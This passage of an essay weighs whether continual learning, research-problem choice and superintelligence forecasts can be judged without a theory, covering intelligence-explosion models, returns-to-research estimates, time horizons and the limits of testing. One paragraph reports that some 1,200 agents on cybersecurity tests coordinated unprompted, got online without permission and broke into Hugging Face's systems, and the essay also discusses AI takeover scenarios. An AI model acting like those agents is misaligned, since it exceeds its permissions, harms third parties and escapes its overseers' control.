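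Letting a model keep changing its parameters would not automatically solve the problem, because new learning can overwrite old. A network with two weights is enough to show how. Its output is

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Suppose it has learned that the input (1, 1) should give 2, with both weights equal to 1. It now has to learn that (1, 0) should give 3. The second input is zero, so gradient descent on this example changes only w₁, which rises to 3. The new answer is right, but the input (1, 1) now gives 4 instead of 2.

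The network could have fit both examples, since the weights 3 and −1 give the right answer for each. Gradient descent didn't find those weights because training no longer included the old example. Engineers can mix old examples in with the new ones, but for a model trained on trillions of tokens, they have to guess which old examples to repeat.

An explanation of continual learning would have to derive how fast a system improves with practice and which old skills each new lesson will damage. It would also have to predict when written notes can adequately replace practice. Notes may be enough for the rules of a board game, but reading a book of advice does not enable a beginner to play the violin.

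### Choosing what to work on

A system capable of open-ended discovery would find new problems worth solving as well as solve the ones people give it. Proving the Riemann hypothesis tests only the ability to solve a given problem, because Bernhard Riemann had already posed it, and it had attracted Alpöge since he was a student. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the work. He started in an easier setting, then moved to one that might let him combine two ideas. He says a key suggestion near the end came from Claude.

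OpenAI divides the work in a similar way. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports the company's estimate that its agents do three days' work for every day its human researchers do. Yet people still set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, according to OpenAI's September post, *Research acceleration* (2026), which has the same main title as the November post. The September post announced that OpenAI had built an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction.

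Few tests measure the ability to choose problems. Epoch's research-design tasks come close, and models fell short on them, as they did on other open-ended tasks. But even an expert's score for a proposal is only a guess at how valuable the research would be.

That value is hard to estimate for people as well. Suppose a problem has a probability p of yielding to a year's work, its solution is worth V, and the work costs c. The expected gain is

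pV − c

A safe problem with p = 0.9, V = 1 and c = 0.5 has an expected gain of 0.4. An ambitious one with p = 0.05, V = 100 and c = 3 has an expected gain of 2, so it is better. But if its V is really 50, half the estimate, its expected gain is −0.5 and the safe problem is better.

A proof-checker can check a model's solution to a problem, but it doesn't measure V, the value of new knowledge. Feedback on V can take decades, which is far too slow for reinforcement learning. AIXI could calculate V, but only with unlimited computing power and an externally supplied reward. An explanation of open-ended discovery would have to derive how an agent with limited time can estimate V early enough to act on it.

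People can evidently judge, to some extent, how important a question is before anyone has answered it. Mathematicians agree that the Riemann hypothesis is important, although nobody has proved it, and they have written hundreds of papers and books on what would follow if it were true. An AI system could learn from that literature which known problems matter, but it would need some other way to recognise a good question that nobody has asked yet.

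## Can claims about superintelligence be judged without a theory?

An AI system that could choose good research problems as well as solve them might take over the work of improving AI. Many forecasts of superintelligence start from this possibility. They usually combine four claims, and each claim needs a different premise:

| Claim | Premise |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence is possible | Nothing stops a machine from far outperforming people at nearly every mental task |
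| It could be far above the human level | The limits on intelligence are much higher than human intelligence |
| It could arrive quickly | AI can speed up AI research faster than new ideas get harder to find |
| It could transform the world, or take it over | People lack intelligence more than they lack time, data or materials |

### Faster, more numerous or smarter

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that performs far better than people in virtually every field. He describes three forms it could take:

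- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. At a million times human speed, it would get through nine centuries of thinking in eight hours.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds whose combined performance far exceeds that of any existing group.
- A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and much smarter, as people are compared with chimpanzees.

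Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, argues that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing. This is a good objection to ranking a language model against a person when each is better at something important. It has less force against Bostrom's definition, because a machine that beat people at virtually everything would rank above them however the abilities were weighted. Kelly also argues that a machine designed to do everything will lose to specialised machines. That may be true, but Bostrom's definition only compares the machine with people.

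The speed and collective forms need very little theory, because anyone who accepts that human-level AI is possible can get to them by arithmetic. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. In one set of tests, models used about 500,000 tokens on tasks of up to a working day. If models could do expert research at that rate, the number of researchers they could replace would be

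10¹³ / (5 × 10⁵) = 2 × 10⁷

or 20 million, give or take a factor of ten. The leading AI companies employ thousands.

Twenty million copies of one researcher would be less useful than 20 million different researchers, because the copies would share the same blind spots. Some problems also cannot be solved just by adding more people. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, doubts that any number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

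Copies can at least organise themselves. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents separate cybersecurity tests. Nobody had told the agents to work together, but they set up a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident doesn't show that the group outperformed skilled human hackers.

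The quality form is more controversial. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that people are already universal explainers, able to understand anything that anyone can understand. Some minds might need more time or memory than others, but tools can supply both. If he is right, no machine could have thoughts that we could not, in principle, understand.

Even if Deutsch is right, real minds and machines have limited time and memory, as both Kelly and Goldfeder et al. point out. Williams reports that the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis is 17 million lines long. A mathematician who checked one line a minute for eight hours a day would need 97 years to finish. A person could perhaps understand any single line, but could not check them all in a career. Deutsch's argument also does not count against the speed and collective forms of superintelligence.

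No known law of physics or theorem rules out machines that can do every mental task brains can do. Machines already outperform everyone at chess and nearly everyone at research mathematics. The claim that superintelligence is possible therefore has good support even without a general theory, although no system yet comes close to outperforming people at almost everything.

### Limits that apply to every mind

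Some limits hold for any intelligence because they follow from mathematics. In November 2026, OpenAI proved such a limit for matrix multiplication, which combines two grids of numbers into a third. Neural networks spend most of their computing time on this operation.

The textbook method for multiplying two n-by-n grids of numbers takes n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes about n^2.81 operations, and by 2024 researchers had lowered the exponent to about 2.371. It cannot go below 2, because the answer has n² entries, and many experts expected the true value to be 2. OpenAI's AI systems have now settled the matter, as Maier (2026) describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. In October the systems reached an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, and Shpilka (2026) has since written out an algorithm for it in *Exposition of OpenAI's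 Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. In November the systems proved that no method can do better, and OpenAI formalised the exponent in Lean.

The proof supposes that a faster method exists. One could then use it repeatedly to shrink a kind of network that checks whether all the words in a list are different. Eventually the network would be smaller than a minimum that OpenAI had proved separately, which is a contradiction.

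For any n of at least 2, the multiplication needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions. With n = 10,000, that is

10,000^2.25 / 2 = 5 × 10⁸

compared with 10¹² for the textbook method. So no mind, however intelligent, will ever reduce the number of multiplications by a factor of more than 2,000. Like Carnot's theorem, this covers methods that nobody has thought of yet.

The bound barely restricts what a superintelligence could do in practice, because it covers only exact answers for arbitrary grids of numbers. An engineer can use an approximation, grids that are mostly zeros, or a neural network that needs fewer multiplications.

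Physics also limits computation. Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so the 20 watts a brain uses could erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. A brain has very roughly 10¹⁴ connections between neurons, each of which carries a signal about once a second. Even if each signal were equivalent to erasing a thousand bits, the brain would be computing at about 1/70,000 of the rate this limit allows.

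That leaves a lot of room for more computation, but nobody knows how much intelligence the extra computation would add. In some tasks it would add little, because they are limited mainly by data. Suppose errors in a weather forecast double every two days. Instruments a thousand times as precise would then extend the forecast by only about 20 days, since 1,000 is about ten doublings. A superintelligence with today's instruments could use their readings better, but it could not recover details that nobody measured.

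Kelly points out that every physical quantity we know of is finite, including temperature, and asks why human intelligence could not already be at the maximum. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, another part of their book's online supplement. They agree that intelligence is not a single quantity and that it has limits, but see no reason for those limits to be near the human range. Brains have constraints that computers do not. Several results since 2017 support their view. For example, if people had been at the maximum in mathematics, AI systems could not have settled so many problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

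The room for improvement above the human level therefore varies by task. It is zero in noughts and crosses, at most a factor of 2,000 in matrix multiplication by one way of counting the work, and unknown in scientific research. Without a theory of how tasks relate, we can't combine these figures into a single measure, so "a thousand times smarter than a person" has no definite meaning.

### When AI improves AI

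The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines" and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, and Chan and colleagues both describe a model of this that comes from the economics of innovation. If A is the quality of AI software, it rises at the rate

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

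E is the amount of research effort. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

Human researchers do not multiply when software gets better. But if AI did all the research on a fixed stock of computers, software that was twice as good could do twice as much research. E would then be proportional to A, and the growth rate of A, which is (dA/dt)/A, would be proportional to A^(λ−β). Economists call λ/β the returns to research, r. In the simplest case, where λ is 1, the growth rate is proportional to

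A^(1−1/r)

If r is above 1, each doubling of A takes less time than the one before. If r is below 1, each takes longer. Chan and colleagues use 4.5 months for the first doubling, which is a recent estimate of how long software takes to halve the computation needed to train a model of given ability. The results for a thousandfold improvement, which is about ten doublings, are

| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
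|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 9.2 years |
| 1.0 | The same | 3.8 years |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 2.4 years |

A fairly small change in r thus makes a difference of almost seven years.

Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages of earlier estimates for three fields of AI research. With these values, each doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the one before, and progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months. A λ of 1.40 would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. This is surprising, since researchers often duplicate each other's work, and Ord and Tadepalli both assume that λ is at most 1. With the same r and a λ of 1, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months.

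François Chollet made a related objection in a 2017 essay, *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He argued that science already improves itself, because discoveries lead to better tools for making discoveries. Yet the resources going into science have grown exponentially while progress has been roughly steady. In the model's terms, a large β has cancelled out the growth in E. This is good evidence that ideas get harder to find, but weaker evidence about AI that does research, because past discoveries did not create new scientists in proportion to their value.

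The model cannot hold indefinitely, because with r = 1.2 it gives infinitely many doublings in about 41 months. Ord traces this to the time each loop takes, from one AI system to its successor. Quality can become infinite by a fixed date only if this time shrinks towards zero, but a training run for a leading model can take three months or more. Ord also shows that the result depends on the formula. For example, if A rises at a rate proportional to A × log A, it grows faster than exponentially but never becomes infinite.

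A deeper problem is what A means. Chan and colleagues want it to cover both cheaper AI and more capable AI, but find it unclear how to weigh one against the other. In practice, most of these models count how many AI researchers a company can run. Ord calls this a "labour explosion". That term fits Bostrom's collective form of superintelligence but not his quality form. Modelling an explosion in intelligence itself would require a measure of intelligence.

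### Estimates of the returns to research

Researchers have estimated r from the history of several kinds of software. Ege Erdil and colleagues studied computer chess in 2024. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, compares the growth in published papers with the rate of software progress. Tadepalli looked at how quickly the computation needed to run a model of a given ability has fallen.

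| Basis of estimate | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Computer chess (Erdil and colleagues) | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Cost of running models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of these ranges include 1, so they don't show whether progress would speed up or slow down. Ho and Whitfill consider the data poor. Counting papers on language misses ideas that came from other fields, such as a technique from computer vision that most language models now use. In addition, economists designed the model for economies in which research and productivity grow by a few per cent a year, not for a workforce that grows a thousandfold.

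The most serious difficulty is that AI research needs computers to run experiments, as well as researchers. Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing accounts for about two-thirds of research input at a leading company. They calculate that r would fall to a third of its value if the number of AI researchers grew while the supply of computers stayed fixed. Even the estimate for language models would then be 0.63, well below 1.

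That calculation assumes a particular trade-off between labour and computers. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) found in their baseline estimate that labour can replace computers fairly easily, which would allow an explosion. But according to Chan and colleagues, the same data support the opposite conclusion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Whether experiments have to grow that much depends on how well small ones predict the results of large ones, which is a question for a theory of deep learning.

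Tadepalli's model adds another condition. AI has to become cheaper to run, or there will be too few automated researchers. It also has to become able to do new kinds of task, or progress will be limited by the people who do the remaining ones. An explosion requires a return above 1 on both counts, and Tadepalli estimates 1.07 for cost and 3.45 for new tasks. In 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs, both returns were above 1 in 49 per cent. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the inputs only reflect the spread of published estimates. The result depends most on how fast running costs fall. Both returns were above 1 in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of rates, and in 85 per cent of those with the fastest fifth.

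Ho and Whitfill propose experiments, such as giving researchers randomly chosen amounts of computing power and comparing how much they achieve. This would directly measure one of the important numbers, but only for human researchers using today's methods. The number could change once AI did the research.

### Time horizons

Tadepalli used METR's time horizons to measure the growth of AI's abilities. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Time horizons doubled about every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, and every 131 days from 2023. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models have a horizon of about one working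 week, and that it doubles every 3.6 months. If that rate continued, the horizon would reach a working year in the summer of 2028.

Time horizons are a less uniform measure than they look. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them 30. Raising an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This may have exaggerated progress while models' horizons were between two and 30 minutes, but it cannot explain the latest doublings, which happened at much longer times.

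Results from work inside companies also differ from METR's. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of task that agents can complete 80 per cent of the time. Extrapolations from METR's results are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If task length doubles every 3.6 months, a constant 33-fold gap would delay a forecast by about 18 months but would not refute it. But Naam also finds that the gap is growing, which would mean that task length is increasing more slowly in real work than on METR's tasks.

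Models' poor judgement is one likely reason for the gap. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

On the other side, Chan and colleagues note that AI systems can sometimes predict better than human experts which research ideas will work. In October 2026, Jaffe and Sherburn published *TasteVal*, a test of how well AI chooses experiments. On eight open-ended problems in AI research, Claude Opus 5.5 decided what to try and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. Claude was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best attempt on each problem by any of 24 human experts, and this efficiency had doubled about every three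 months since December 2025. This matters for the growth model because a researcher who needs fewer experiments also needs fewer computers. But eight test problems are still far from a research programme that may take years to produce results.

### Why forecasts differ

AI may already be speeding up its own development. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR guessed AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, but warned that the cause is uncertain.

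That estimate led the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to change its predictions within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. By this they mean, roughly, an AI that a company would prefer to the world's best human researchers. Previously, even the forecaster who expected it soonest gave it only a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029.

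Ege Erdil, whose work on chess gave the lowest estimate of r in the table, expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published on 27 November 2026, he gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040, which is not directly comparable with 2027 because full automation covers far more than AI research. But Lifland and colleagues also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, a year before Erdil's cutoff.

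METR's finding is weaker support for an early date than it may seem, because AI can speed up research without causing an explosion. If AI made every researcher twice as productive, progress would get faster at first, even with r = 0.8, then slow down as ideas became harder to find. Distinguishing the two would require seeing the speed-up keep growing without more computers or people, but companies have been adding both.

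Extrapolation can therefore support fairly definite predictions about the next year, since the trends have held for several years and would have to break quickly for those predictions to fail. Predictions about what happens after AI takes over the research depend on the value of r under conditions nobody has observed. Current estimates of r are too uncertain to settle the disagreement between the AI Futures Project and Erdil.

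### What more thinking can do

Kelly calls the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress "thinkism". He argues that no amount of thought will reveal how cells age, because someone has to do the experiments, and those have to wait for the cells to age.

Suppose that designing a drug takes four years and testing it takes six. A mind that thought infinitely fast would cut the total from ten years to six. Suppose also that only one candidate in ten passes its tests. A company that tests candidates one after another will need 60 years of testing on average to find a drug that works. A superintelligence that could pick candidates with an even chance of passing would need 12. Greater intelligence can therefore shorten the search by reducing the number of experiments that fail, even though it cannot speed up an experiment on living cells.

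The premise that intelligence is the main thing people lack is close to true in some fields and false in others. It fits mathematics and much of software, where AI progress has been fastest, but it fits medicine less well. Chan and colleagues note that this difference could make it easier to cause harm than to prevent it. AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one person at a time.

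In a 2017 essay, Chollet questioned whether intelligence gives an individual much power. He argued that a mind works only as part of a situation that includes a body, a culture and a set of tools, and that people with extremely high IQs rarely achieve extraordinary things. He also cited the no-free-lunch theorems. Yudkowsky replied the same year that the real world is far from a random choice among all possible worlds.

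Yudkowsky and Soares would answer the point about IQ by comparing species. They write that human intelligence has many limits but still put people on the moon, which no chimpanzee could do. People differ from one another in intelligence much less than they differ from chimpanzees, so Chollet's evidence comes from a very narrow range.

The comparison with chimpanzees is better evidence that a superintelligence would eventually gain power than that it would gain power quickly. People had brains much like ours for tens of thousands of years before they built a city, because they first had to accumulate knowledge. An AI system would not have to wait as long, since it starts with most of what people have written down. But it would still have to learn things that nobody has written down, and it would face people who could notice what it was doing and respond. To say that a superintelligence would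 certainly take over, or certainly fail to, someone would need a way to predict such contests. So far, people can only argue from a few cases that differ from this one in important ways.

### Building without understanding

The absence of a theory does not make superintelligence unlikely. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Rich Sutton reviewed 70 years of AI research. Researchers had repeatedly tried to build their own understanding of chess, speech or vision into their programs, but in the long run, general methods of search and learning that used growing computing power did better. Large language models have followed the same pattern, and their makers did not need to know what intelligence is to build them.

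The history of flight is similar. When Wilbur and Orville Wright's gliders produced much less lift than published tables predicted, the brothers built a wind tunnel and tested about 200 small wings. They flew in 1903, some 15 years before Ludwig Prandtl published a practical theory for calculating the lift of a real wing. Trial and error was enough because the brothers could see a bad wing's faults immediately.

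Some faults take longer to appear. The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in 1952. Its makers had put a section of the cabin through many thousands of simulated flights, yet two Comets broke up in the air in 1954, each after fewer than 1,300 real flights. Investigators found that repeated changes in pressure had cracked the metal. The test section had lasted longer because its makers had earlier exposed it to much higher pressure, which strengthened the metal around its weak points. The test was careful, but without a better understanding of metal fatigue, nobody realised that the section no longer represented the aircraft.

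Tests of AI have calculable limits. If a system passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 attempts. If 20 million automated researchers each completed one task a day, a serious failure rate of one in 1,000 would mean 20,000 failures a day. To establish a rate below one in a million, a company would need about 3 million tests without a failure, and there could still be up to 20 failures a day.

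More tests can reduce that number, but only if the system meets the same kinds of situations in use as in the tests. A superintelligence would have abilities that no earlier system had, and it might face situations its testers had not imagined. To justify a guarantee about those situations, engineers would have to know why the system behaves as it does, not only how often it has behaved well.
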